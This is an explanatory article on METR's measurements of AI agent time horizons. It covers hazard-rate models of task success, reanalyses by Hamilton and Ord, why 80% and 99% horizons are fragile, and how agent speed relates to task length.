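| Task length | Exponential | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Logistic, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 16 hours | less than 0.01% | 3% | 6% |

For tasks between 15 minutes and four hours long, the Weibull and logistic curves differ by at most about six percentage points. Detecting a difference that small takes many tasks, and METR's original set had few long ones. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in that set were between one and four hours long.

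### What a constant hazard rate would show

Ord fitted exponential curves to METR's results for six agents. They fit better than METR's logistic curves for some agents, worse for others, and about equally well overall. He preferred the exponential because it has one parameter instead of two, and because he thought a constant hazard rate was a more likely starting point. He did not do a formal statistical comparison of the two fits, but recommended that someone do one.

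He tentatively concluded from the fit that long tasks consist of many subtasks in sequence, where failing any one fails the whole task, and that current agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. An agent that recovered well could fail a subtask and still complete the task. He called this indirect evidence and left open whether it would hold for other kinds of tasks.

Even a perfect exponential fit would not show that an agent fails through chance errors, because the same curve can arise when it never makes any. Suppose software tasks draw on a large pool of subtasks, and an agent can do 98% of them every time and the other 2% never. A task made of 34 subtasks picked at random from the pool has about a 50% chance of containing none of the impossible ones. With 68 subtasks, the chance is about 25%. Success falls exponentially with length, as in the p^n formula, but the hazard rate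 now measures the share of the pool that the agent cannot do.

Some readers of Ord's model prefer this interpretation, which implies that the agent needs training on the subtasks it can't do, rather than more careful work. Ord's two conclusions then hold only in part. Failing one subtask still fails the task, but the agent may be good at recovering from its slips.

There must also be some subtasks that an agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails, because models often do better when they reason for longer before they act. Extra reasoning shouldn't matter for a subtask that the agent always gets right or can't do at all.

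### Hamilton's reanalysis and Ord's revision

Gus Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming a constant hazard rate, to find out whether larger AI models had become better at getting through long tasks without failing. He took the idea from a puzzle in cancer research. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a human and lives longer, so if every cell carried the same constant risk, whales would die of cancer before they reached maturity. They don't, probably because large, long-lived animals have evolved better ways of correcting errors.

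He fitted a Weibull curve and a logistic curve to each model's results and compared them using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. He repeated the analysis on random resamples of the runs and of the tasks to see how uncertain the estimates were. He also checked the results with a hierarchical Bayesian model.

The shape parameter was below 1 for every model, so the estimated hazard rate always fell with task length. Leading models had values between about 0.6 and 0.9. The people who attempted METR's tasks had a value of about 0.37, which means a much steeper fall. Larger and more capable models had lower hazard rates overall, but Hamilton found no correlation between a model's size and its shape parameter. When METR released new data in early February, he reran the analysis and the results changed little.

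Hamilton took these figures to show how agents behave during a task. In his view, models get better as they go rather than accumulating errors. He argued that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, whereas models keep a higher background rate of random failure throughout. Larger models would then lower the risk of failure throughout a task, but developers would also need to train agents to become more reliable as a task goes on. He added that he was estimating two correlated parameters from limited data, and that the results for small models that fail almost immediately are doubtful.

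The Weibull curve also fitted no better than METR's logistic curve. The Weibull fitted better for seven of the 14 language models in the comparison and the logistic for the other seven, while the hierarchical analysis slightly favoured the logistic. Hamilton estimated that it would take more than 10,000 tasks to tell the two curves apart on very easy tasks, where they differ most.

Ord changed his mind within two weeks of Hamilton's post. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), he wrote that AI agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. He was convinced because every model had a Weibull shape parameter significantly below 1. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, because the exponential is a special case of the Weibull, so the Weibull can never fit worse. He put the shape parameters at around 0.6, the lower end of Hamilton's range, with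 little change as models improved. He slightly preferred the Weibull to the logistic because he considered it more plausible before seeing any data.

Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord. It had an excellent 50% horizon when METR first measured it, but only an average 80% horizon. A low shape parameter would produce that combination, because success would drop early and level off later. After seeing Hamilton's preliminary results, which did not yet include this model, Ord was quite sure that its shape parameter would be close to the human one. Instead, the model's shape parameter resembled that of other AI agents, while its overall hazard rate resembled that of humans. Ord suspects that the data for any individual model are too noisy to explain the mismatch. That is a reasonable guess, since METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that the results depend heavily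 on which types of task happen to be common at a given length, and that this uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction.

### Why a falling hazard rate does not mean that runs get safer

METR's curve compares runs on different tasks, such as those that take people ten minutes and those that take an hour. It doesn't track the same runs over time, as a medical survival study follows the same patients from month to month. The data record each run as a single success or failure on a task of a given length. If an agent ruins a four-hour task with its first command, the data show a failure at a four-hour task, just as they would if it had gone wrong at the end.

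Unless the first hour of a four-hour task is as risky as a whole one-hour task, a falling curve of this kind does not show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. There is no particular reason to expect the two to be equally risky, since an engineer's first hour on a large unfamiliar program is quite different from an hour-long repair to a short script. Researchers who followed individual runs have found little sign that the risk falls. In the artificial tasks of Sinha and colleagues, models became less accurate as a run went on, and Guo and colleagues also inferred an error rate that rises from move to move.

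The middle of METR's range gives another reason for doubt. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30. If task length were time within a run, this would mean that agents hardly ever fail between the 2nd and the 30th minute, then begin to fail again. It is far more likely that METR's 2-minute tasks are unusually hard for their length, or its 30-minute tasks unusually easy. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in the logistic formula with a flexible curve that could follow this flat stretch. On all 12 of their measures, the new curve predicted tasks left out of the fitting better than a logistic curve did. Like the logistic curve, the Weibull curve can't follow a flat stretch in the middle.

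If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the average hazard rate falls even when each task's rate is constant. For example, half the tasks of every length might be easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half hard, with a half-life of one hour.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Prediction from a constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
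| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 6% |

The last column takes the average success rate at one hour and assumes that the same share of successes is lost with every further hour. In the example, the actual losses shrink. Average success is 23% lower on two-hour tasks than on one-hour tasks, 14% lower on four-hour tasks than on three-hour tasks, and only 9% lower on eight-hour tasks than on seven-hour tasks. The agent's hazard rate on a given task never falls during a run, but someone who saw only the averages would conclude that it falls by more than half. At eight hours the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, so almost every success comes from an easy one, and the average hazard rate approaches the low rate of the easy tasks.

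The same reasoning covers both of the curves that fit METR's data. Every Weibull curve with a shape parameter below 1 equals an average of exponential curves with different half-lives. The logistic curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1/(1 + t/59), is also such an average. It arises exactly if each task has a constant hazard rate and those rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/59 per minute, with many low rates and a few high ones. A better fit therefore could not show whether the agent's hazard rate falls during a task or the tasks vary in difficulty.

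Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper, writing that some tasks may be easier than others per unit of time, and that averaging over them would make the hazard rate appear to decline. His revision does not return to the point. Hamilton's analysis refutes a constant hazard rate for METR's tasks taken together, but it leaves open whether the rate is constant within each task.

### How much tasks of the same length differ

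A February 2026 Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data estimated how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It gave each task a difficulty score that depended partly on how long the task takes humans and partly on a component specific to that task. Raising that component by one standard deviation had the same effect as multiplying the task's length by about 4.7. So a one-hour task that is one standard deviation harder than usual is as hard for AI systems as a typical 4.7-hour task, and one that is one standard deviation easier is like a 13-minute task. At two standard deviations, the factor is more than 20.

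That much variation between tasks is enough to produce Hamilton's result. Suppose that each task has a constant hazard rate, but that half-lives among tasks of the same length follow a log-normal distribution in which one standard deviation is a factor of 4.7. As the average success rate falls from about 80% to 40%, the success curve is close to a Weibull with a shape parameter of about 0.65, which is within Hamilton's range and near Ord's 0.6. The agreement is suggestive but not a test, because the Bayesian analysis assumed a logistic curve for each task instead of an exponential one.

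Some of the 4.7-fold spread also comes from errors in the human times. If METR lists a task at one hour but it would take a typical professional three, an agent with a constant hazard rate runs three times the expected risk on it. A set of tasks with inaccurate lengths would therefore show a falling hazard rate even if the tasks were equally hard for their true length. These errors could be large, since many of the times are based on only an expert's estimate or a few successful attempts. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

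If the mix of tasks determines the shape of the curve, the shape should be about the same for every generation of models, since they all attempted much the same tasks, whereas if it depends on how an agent works, it should differ between a model from 2023 and a later one trained for long tasks. The evidence favours the mix of tasks. Hamilton found no relation between a model's size and its shape parameter, and Ord saw little change over the years. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed an earlier finding from METR that logistic curves predict better when every model has the same slope. In the 2025 data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, as would happen if progress stretched the whole curve without changing its shape.

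The low human value of 0.37 is harder to explain this way, because people attempted METR's tasks too. But unlike each model's curve, the human curve pools people of different ability, which adds a second mixture and lowers the shape parameter further. Any comparison between people and models depends heavily on whether this explains the whole gap.

### Missing abilities and chance errors

Variation in task difficulty explains the shape of the curve, but not whether the agent struggles with hard tasks because it is likely to slip or because it lacks an ability. Repeated attempts at the same task help to distinguish these causes.

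METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks near its 50% horizon are better evidence about the cause of the fall in success than any of the fitted curves. GPT-5 solved about a third of these tasks in all six runs, a third in none and a third in some. Even if its chances of success on these tasks had been spread evenly between 0% and 100%, all six runs would have agreed on only two tasks in seven. They agreed on about two in three, so its chances on most of these tasks must have been close to 0% or 100%.

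The pattern extends beyond GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian looked at every combination of 26 AI systems and METR's 228 tasks. They calculated that if success depended only on chance and how long a task takes humans, about 60% of the sets of runs would be unanimous (all successes or all failures), because many tasks are much too easy or much too hard for a given system. The actual figure was 83%.

Nguyen and Fithian also concluded that a single difficulty score per task cannot fully describe these results. A task can be harder for one system than the task's general difficulty and the system's general ability would suggest, so they allowed for extra similarity between runs by the same system on the same task. Similarly, in Pushkin and Abbé's puzzles, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 each got certain steps wrong nearly every time, but the steps were different for each system. Systems appear to have their own weaknesses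 in addition to finding the same tasks hard.

GPT-5 succeeded in every run on some tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is evidence against accumulated error as the full explanation for the fall in success with task length. These tasks were long enough to involve many steps, and GPT-5 either made no fatal mistakes or repaired its mistakes in time. If each minute of human working time carried the same risk of failure, such consistent success at that length would be rare. The hazard rate on these tasks is far below the average for tasks of their length.

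The tasks that GPT-5 always failed are harder to interpret. Some probably require knowledge or a skill that it lacks. Others may contain a step that it can do but almost always gets wrong, which in practice has the same effect. A few may be faulty. METR says it doesn't report a 99% horizon partly because that measure is sensitive to broken tasks. A task with a faulty scorer would look the same as one that requires a missing ability, since every system would fail it every time.

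Chance clearly plays a part in the remaining third of tasks. GPT-5 has sometimes succeeded at these tasks, so its failures can't come from entirely lacking a necessary ability. But some failures may come from borderline subtasks that it solves only on some attempts, and a count of successes doesn't separate those from careless slips.

When METR introduced its measure in March 2025, Kwa and colleagues wrote that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills and knowledge needed for single steps. Their impression came from models with horizons of an hour or less. The GPT-5 results support it for perhaps a third of the tasks near the horizon. For another third, something specific in the task seems to be the obstacle.

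If particular obstacles are so important, success falls with length partly because longer tasks give them more chances to occur. Longer tasks may also be harder in other ways. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, in which the goal is less clear or the situation less orderly. If long tasks also tend to be messier, this explains part of the fall. Outside software, the link between length and success can be weak. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found little correlation between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding videos, and other researchers found the same across a wide range of economically useful work. A risk attached to each minute of human time would describe those tasks poorly.

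To measure a true hazard rate, researchers would need many attempts at the same four-hour tasks. For each failure, they would have to find the error that the agent never repaired and work out how long a person would have needed to reach that point. If agents become less likely to make such errors as they work, the runs still on course after three hours of this human time should fail less often in the fourth hour than all runs did in the first.

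## Time horizons at 50, 80 and 99 per cent success

METR publishes two time horizons for most models, one at 50% success and one at 80%, and the second is often only a tenth as long as the first. The gap matters to anyone deciding which tasks to delegate to a model. But both horizons come from a single fitted curve, and much of the gap depends on how METR fits it, so the gap is less direct evidence of unreliability than it appears.

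### The latest estimates

METR last updated its results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best public models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That would be roughly 40 hours, most likely at 50% success, the rate METR uses for its headline results.

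Faisal also reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Estimates of this rate depend on which models are counted. The 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months. In January 2026, METR put it at 196 days for all models since 2019, but only 89 days for models since 2024. Newsroom America's figure of four months for the older chart therefore fits only the later models on that chart. The 50% horizon rose from 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 40 hours with GPT-6 Astra in September, which is about 1.7 doublings in seven months, or four months each. This is only a rough check, because METR used different sets of tasks for the two figures.

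Progress has been faster than at least one well-informed forecaster expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, recalls predicting in January that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. A possible bias in the doubling time remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, who finish sooner, the listed lengths of those tasks are too short relative to those of the easier tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without data that METR has not released.

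In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues against extrapolating recent 80% horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of model ability. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with each rise of about five points on the index. Naam's figures imply 80% horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI's agents and six for Google's, but on the companies' own work the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 and 9 minutes respectively.

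For older models, both horizons come from the same edition of METR's tasks, so they can be compared directly. In the January 2026 edition, METR added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and changed 53 others. The number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31.

| Model | Edition and date of estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | original, March 2025 | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
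| Claude Opus 4.5 | original, December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | enlarged, February 2026 | 4 min | 37 sec | 0.15 |
| Claude 3 Opus | enlarged, February 2026 | 4 min | 29 sec | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | enlarged, February 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | enlarged, corrected March 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | enlarged, May 2026 | at least 16 h | about 4 h | at most 0.25 |

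The figures for the strongest models are very uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the data did little to limit how high the estimate could go. The estimate was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that this apparent acceleration may be a statistical artefact. The enlarged edition of METR's task suite contained no task longer than 30 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 80% horizon of four hours, which Naam takes from METR's chart, is at least within the range the tasks cover.

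### What the ratio of the two horizons can show

Each curve that analysts have fitted to METR's data implies a particular ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons. With a constant hazard rate, the success rate on a task of length t is 2^(−t/T), where T is the 50% horizon. Success falls to 80% at t = 0.32T, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For a Weibull curve with shape parameter κ, the ratio is 0.32^(1/κ). That is 0.15 when κ is 0.6, the value Ord considers typical of AI agents, and 0.05 when κ is 0.37, the value Hamilton found for people.

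The corrected figures for Opus 4.6 give a ratio of 0.10 between the 80% and 50% horizons. Taken at face value, this is far too low for a constant hazard rate and corresponds to a shape parameter of about 0.49, between the values for AI agents and people. Opus 4.5 has almost the same ratio. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* concluded that the model did well mainly on longer tasks, since its 80% horizon was about the same as older models'.

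METR doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately, which is a problem for this test. On a logistic curve, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is (1/4)^(1/b), where b is the slope of the curve, so two models with the same slope have the same ratio even if one has a horizon of a minute and the other of a day. A low ratio shows that METR fitted a shallow curve to that model's results, which can happen for reasons that have little to do with tasks near either horizon.

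There is also good reason to doubt that the slopes of different models really differ. When METR compared several kinds of curve in March 2026, a logistic curve with one slope for all models best predicted results on unseen tasks. A shared slope gives every model the same ratio, so much of the variation in the table is probably noise. It changes the ratio for Opus 4.6 from 0.10 to about 0.19.

A low ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon doesn't show that an agent makes random mistakes, either. An agent that makes none would always succeed or always fail at a given task, and more tasks would be beyond it as they got longer. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty by the 4.7-fold spread from the February 2026 reanalysis, this agent's 80% horizon is 0.27 of its 50% horizon. If each task instead carries a constant risk of failure per minute, with the same spread between tasks, the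 ratio is about 0.18. Mixed difficulty alone therefore accounts for most of the gap between the horizons.

The 80% horizon is still useful to someone who knows only how long a task is. With Opus 4.6, that person should expect one failure in five on tasks of about an hour, even though the model completes half of the tasks that take 12 hours. Someone who can tell in advance which tasks suit the model can safely give it much longer ones.

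### Why the 80% figure is fragile

METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. These failures strongly affect the fit, because one failure on a task where the curve predicts 99.9% success counts against it as heavily as ten failures on tasks where it predicts 50%. The fitted curve is therefore shallower, so that it predicts more failures on easy tasks. A shallower curve also predicts less success on tasks of an hour and more on tasks of a day, so the 80% horizon gets shorter and the 50% horizon gets longer.

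To show how short tasks affect the estimated horizons, METR altered the results for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Changing only the results on tasks far shorter than either horizon therefore raised the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from 0.10 to above 0.2.

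An error in METR's program had a similar effect until March 2026. The program penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This made the 50% horizon too long by as much as a quarter for the strongest models, and the 80% horizon too short for nearly all models. Removing the penalty lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes and raised its 80% horizon from 63 to 70 minutes.

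The shape of METR's curve also causes difficulty for 80% horizons under half an hour. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where a tiny improvement can move the point at which success crosses 80% from a few minutes to half an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 have 80% horizons in this range, at 15 and 27 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading a horizon together with plots that show how well the underlying measure works, and the November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes an appendix of diagnostics.

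Errors in task lengths also affect the time horizons. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates it uses when no one has completed a task are within a factor of four. So a task with an estimated length of one hour has a one-in-five chance of having a true length of less than 15 minutes or more than four hours.

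These errors in the listed task times push the two horizons in opposite directions. When a five-hour task is listed as one hour, an agent's failure on it counts as a failure on a short task, which lowers the 80% horizon. The longest listed times are the most likely to be overestimates, so success on those tasks makes a strong model's 50% horizon too long.

METR doesn't know the size of the error in each task's length, so it can't remove the errors directly. It used a method called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation) to estimate what the horizons would be without them. It added artificial errors of increasing size to the task lengths, measured how far the horizons moved, and extended the trend back to zero error. The table gives METR's results for Opus 4.6 under four models of success. The uncorrected horizons are calculated from the percentage changes METR reports. The "ceiling" curve never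 predicts more than 99.5% success, however easy the task.

| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% and 80% horizons before correction | Ratio | 50% and 80% horizons after correction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12 h; 1 h 10 min | 0.10 | 7 h 38 min; 1 h 16 min | 0.17 |
| Logistic with ceiling | 11 h 13 min; 1 h 17 min | 0.11 | 7 h 4 min; 1 h 25 min | 0.20 |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8 h 21 min; 1 h 36 min | 0.19 | 7 h 51 min; 1 h 30 min | 0.19 |
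| Weibull | 11 h 10 min; 1 h 8 min | 0.10 | 6 h 49 min; 1 h 14 min | 0.18 |

The ratios differ by a factor of two before the correction, but afterwards they all lie between 0.17 and 0.20. These values would correspond to Weibull shape parameters of about 0.63 to 0.70, within the range Hamilton found for leading models. On this evidence, Opus 4.6 is not unusually unreliable for a model with its 50% horizon. Its very low ratio came largely from inaccurate task lengths and an imprecise slope estimate.

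The corrected figures are doubtful because the method extends a trend into a region with no data. When METR added as much error as it believes the task lengths already contain, the effect on the 50% horizon ranged from nothing to an increase of 150%. In a simpler check, treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by only 10 to 15%, so exaggerated lengths for the longest tasks can't explain all of the longest estimates. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%, which is modest given how wide they already are.

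METR also tried eight other ways of drawing the curve, including averages that assume no particular formula. Across the methods, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

The choice of tasks matters even more than the choice of curve. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR left them out, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, or about five hours, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that fall came from removing a few tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. In one of them, training a small chat model, Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple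 checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at optimisation tasks, which RE-Bench includes.

### Typical and marginal horizons

When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, "80% horizon" can mean two things. An agent's typical 80% horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of success on a task of medium difficulty for that length. Its marginal 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds in 80% of attempts across all tasks of that length. The marginal horizon is shorter because an agent with an 80% chance on the medium task can gain at most 20 percentage points on an easier one but lose up to 80 on a harder one.

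Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate on each task and a half-life of ten hours on tasks of medium difficulty, with the same 4.7-fold spread around them. Its typical 80% horizon is about 3 hours 13 minutes, but its marginal 80% horizon is about 1 hour 36 minutes. At 50% success the two are closer, at 10 hours and 8.8 hours, so the distinction matters more as the required success rate rises. A company that assigns tasks without knowing how hard they are should use the marginal horizon.

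The dispute is over which of the two horizons METR publishes. METR estimates the marginal horizon, because it fits one curve to an agent's results on all tasks, with no separate term for how hard a task is, so failures on unusually hard tasks pull the curve down. If it published the typical horizon instead, its 80% figures would be too optimistic about work of unknown difficulty, by about a factor of two in this example. METR's estimate may still be poor if the logistic curve has the wrong shape, but the refits of Opus 4.6 suggest that the published 80% horizon is too short rather than too long.

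METR lists a separate difficulty term among several improvements it has not thoroughly explored, and thinks adding one is fairly unlikely to move the horizons outside their confidence intervals. This is only weak reassurance because the intervals can be very wide. The one for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

Some work needs far more than 80% reliability, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon for any model. METR says it would need many more tasks to measure one, and that these would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on accurately. A 99% horizon would also be more sensitive to the method of analysis.

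A benchmark would need roughly 300 varied tasks in each band of task length to test whether an agent is 99% reliable. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing all of 100 different tasks, so a perfect score on 100 is weak evidence of 99% reliability. Its chance of passing all of 300 is about 5%. METR's enlarged edition had only 228 tasks in total, ranging from a second to more than 20 hours. Running the same few tasks hundreds of times would not help much, because an agent often gets the same result on every attempt at a task.

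Measuring a 99% time horizon would also require the share of faulty tasks to be well below 1%. If the scorer rejects correct answers on 1% of tasks, a perfect agent scores 99%, and one that fails 1% of the time scores about 98%.

Calculating the 99% horizon from the existing curves doesn't work, because curves that agree at 50% can differ more than tenfold at 99%. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a constant hazard rate gives a 99% horizon of 52 seconds, and a logistic curve with a slope of 1 gives 36 seconds. A Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 gives 3 seconds, a twelfth of the logistic value, and one with a shape of 0.55 gives about a twentieth of the logistic value.

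The refits of Opus 4.6 differ almost as much. The logistic curve fitted to the model alone implies a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds, the Weibull curve about 8 seconds, and the logistic curve with a shared slope about 2 minutes. None of these is a credible measurement, because they depend on how often the model fails tasks that take people a few seconds, and those failures may be unrelated to the reasons it fails on tasks that take people a day.

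People may not have a 99% horizon either. METR cites research on human reliability that suggests people fail between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks. Someone who fails 1 in 100 would barely reach 99% on even the shortest tasks. People complete long projects that need more reliability than this because they check their own work and each other's. A test that gives an agent one attempt and no reviewer leaves out much of that checking.

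### Whether 50% is too low a bar

Marcus objects that METR credits a system with tasks it gets right only half the time. METR replies that the trends for the 50% and 80% horizons are very similar, and that it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. Both can be right, because Marcus is describing how good the systems are now and METR is describing how fast they are improving. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, accepts that the two horizons improve at similar rates but stresses that the 80% horizons are far shorter.

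METR's figures mostly support its claim about the trend. In the February 2026 edition, the 50% horizon grew about 220-fold and the 80% horizon about 100-fold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The 50% horizon therefore doubled every 4.5 months and the 80% horizon every 5.2 months. Some of the difference probably comes from the shallow slope for Opus 4.6, which METR's later correction made slightly steeper.

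If the trends run in parallel, requiring more reliability delays progress by a fixed amount. At a ratio of 0.10, the 80% horizon is 3.3 doublings behind the 50% horizon, or just over a year at one doubling every four months. At the corrected ratio of about 0.18, the delay is ten months. The measured horizons fit this well. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026, a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

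By the same reasoning, the delay for 99% success would be between 2 and 3.5 years for the logistic and Weibull curves with slopes of 1 and 0.6. This conclusion is much weaker because it assumes that the curves hold far beyond the data and that agents fail the easiest tasks less often as they improve. If a fixed share of failures came from a problem that longer horizons don't fix, such as misread instructions, the 99% horizon could stay near zero while the 50% and 80% horizons kept doubling.

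Even an 80% success rate on METR's tasks may not carry over to other work. Witkin cites differences that METR acknowledges. METR scores the tasks automatically, they involve no other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake has serious consequences in very few of them. When a mistake does have serious consequences, an agent is less likely to recover from it, so each step has to be more reliable to reach the same success rate.

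## When speed limits a long task

METR's time horizons leave out how long the agent takes, so they can't show whether it is too slow for a given job. Whether it is too slow depends on what it spends its time on. A model that generates text faster shortens only part of a long task, and often not the largest part.

### Four meanings of speed

"Speed" can mean the number of tokens a model writes per second, the number of actions an agent needs, the wall-clock time it takes to finish a task, or the amount of work many copies complete in a day. The same system can be fast by one of these measures and slow by another. For example, a model that writes slowly may still finish early because it needs few actions.

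Suppose an agent takes n actions one after another. For each action it writes g tokens at v tokens per second, then waits w seconds for a program to run or a page to load. Its wall-clock time is

T = n × (g/v + w)

An agent that takes 60 actions, writing 1,000 tokens for each at 50 tokens per second and waiting 40 seconds each time, needs 60 × (20 + 40) seconds, or one hour. Doubling the writing speed cuts this to 50 minutes, while halving the number of actions cuts it to 30 minutes, because each avoided action saves both writing and waiting time.

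Ten copies of the original agent can complete ten separate repairs in that hour, but each repair still takes an hour. An agent's serial speed improves when it writes faster, takes fewer actions or waits less, and wall-clock time measures the combined effect. Extra copies shorten a task only if some of its parts are independent, or if several copies attempt the whole task and the first success is good enough.

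### How fast agents are

METR attributes much of agents' speed advantage over people to their taking fewer actions. Agents often write a piece of code in one go where a person would revise it several times, and they need to look up fewer things. Many also write code much faster than people. METR gives no figure more exact than "several times faster" because the time varies greatly with the company that runs the model and how the agent is set up.

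The comparison somewhat overstates agents' speed advantage, because it covers only tasks they complete and the people in it are new to the software. Since contractors took at least five times as long as maintainers on METR's own programs, an agent four times as fast as a contractor could still be slower than the person who normally does the job.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules players must discover for themselves, lets researchers count actions directly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its maximum reasoning effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. According to R&D World, the baseline is the median person and the 96% refers to levels that Astra completed. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the benchmark, had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure.

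Astra achieved those counts with the Provider Adapter harness, a scaffold that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations (compaction). In ARC Prize's neutral Standard harness, Astra scored only 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra solved 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting with both harnesses. On these, runs with the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times faster. Halving the tokens would make a run only about twice as fast if each token took the same time, so the adapter must have saved time in other ways too.

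Memory explains at least some of the difference. The benchmark's usual harness discards the oldest messages once a conversation exceeds 175,000 characters, so the model loses its record of what it saw and did earlier. When OpenAI used compaction instead, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher with fewer output tokens. An agent that has forgotten what a button does may have to press it again, so the number of actions depends on the harness as well as the model.

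Fewer actions don't always mean less time. ARC Prize counts moves rather than seconds, and a player who thinks for ten minutes before each move can need very few moves but still take hours.

### Faster systems and better systems

Clock speed is a poor guide to how soon a large language model will solve a problem. A modern processor goes through billions of cycles per second, while a neuron fires at most a few hundred times. But the model performs an enormous number of operations to write a single token, and it may need thousands of tokens to solve a problem. The difference in speed between processors and neurons therefore doesn't show that AI systems think millions of times faster than people.

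Systems that handle a wider range of work, or check more possibilities before they act, usually take longer per step. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than GPT-4, and GPT-4 took longer per token than its weaker predecessor, GPT-3.5. But it would be odd to say that the calculator thinks faster than GPT-4, because it can't do most of what GPT-4 does. Comparing a system's speed with a person's makes sense only for tasks that both can do, and the hardest of those tasks are the most informative.

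The same point affects forecasts that AI will speed up science. If language models become able to do research on their own, and their scaffolds add little delay, they may keep the speed advantage they already have on easier work. But they may need long searches through many alternatives to match a good researcher, which could make them slower than people at hard problems, though still faster at easy ones. Early chess programs similarly needed more time than strong human players to find equally good moves.

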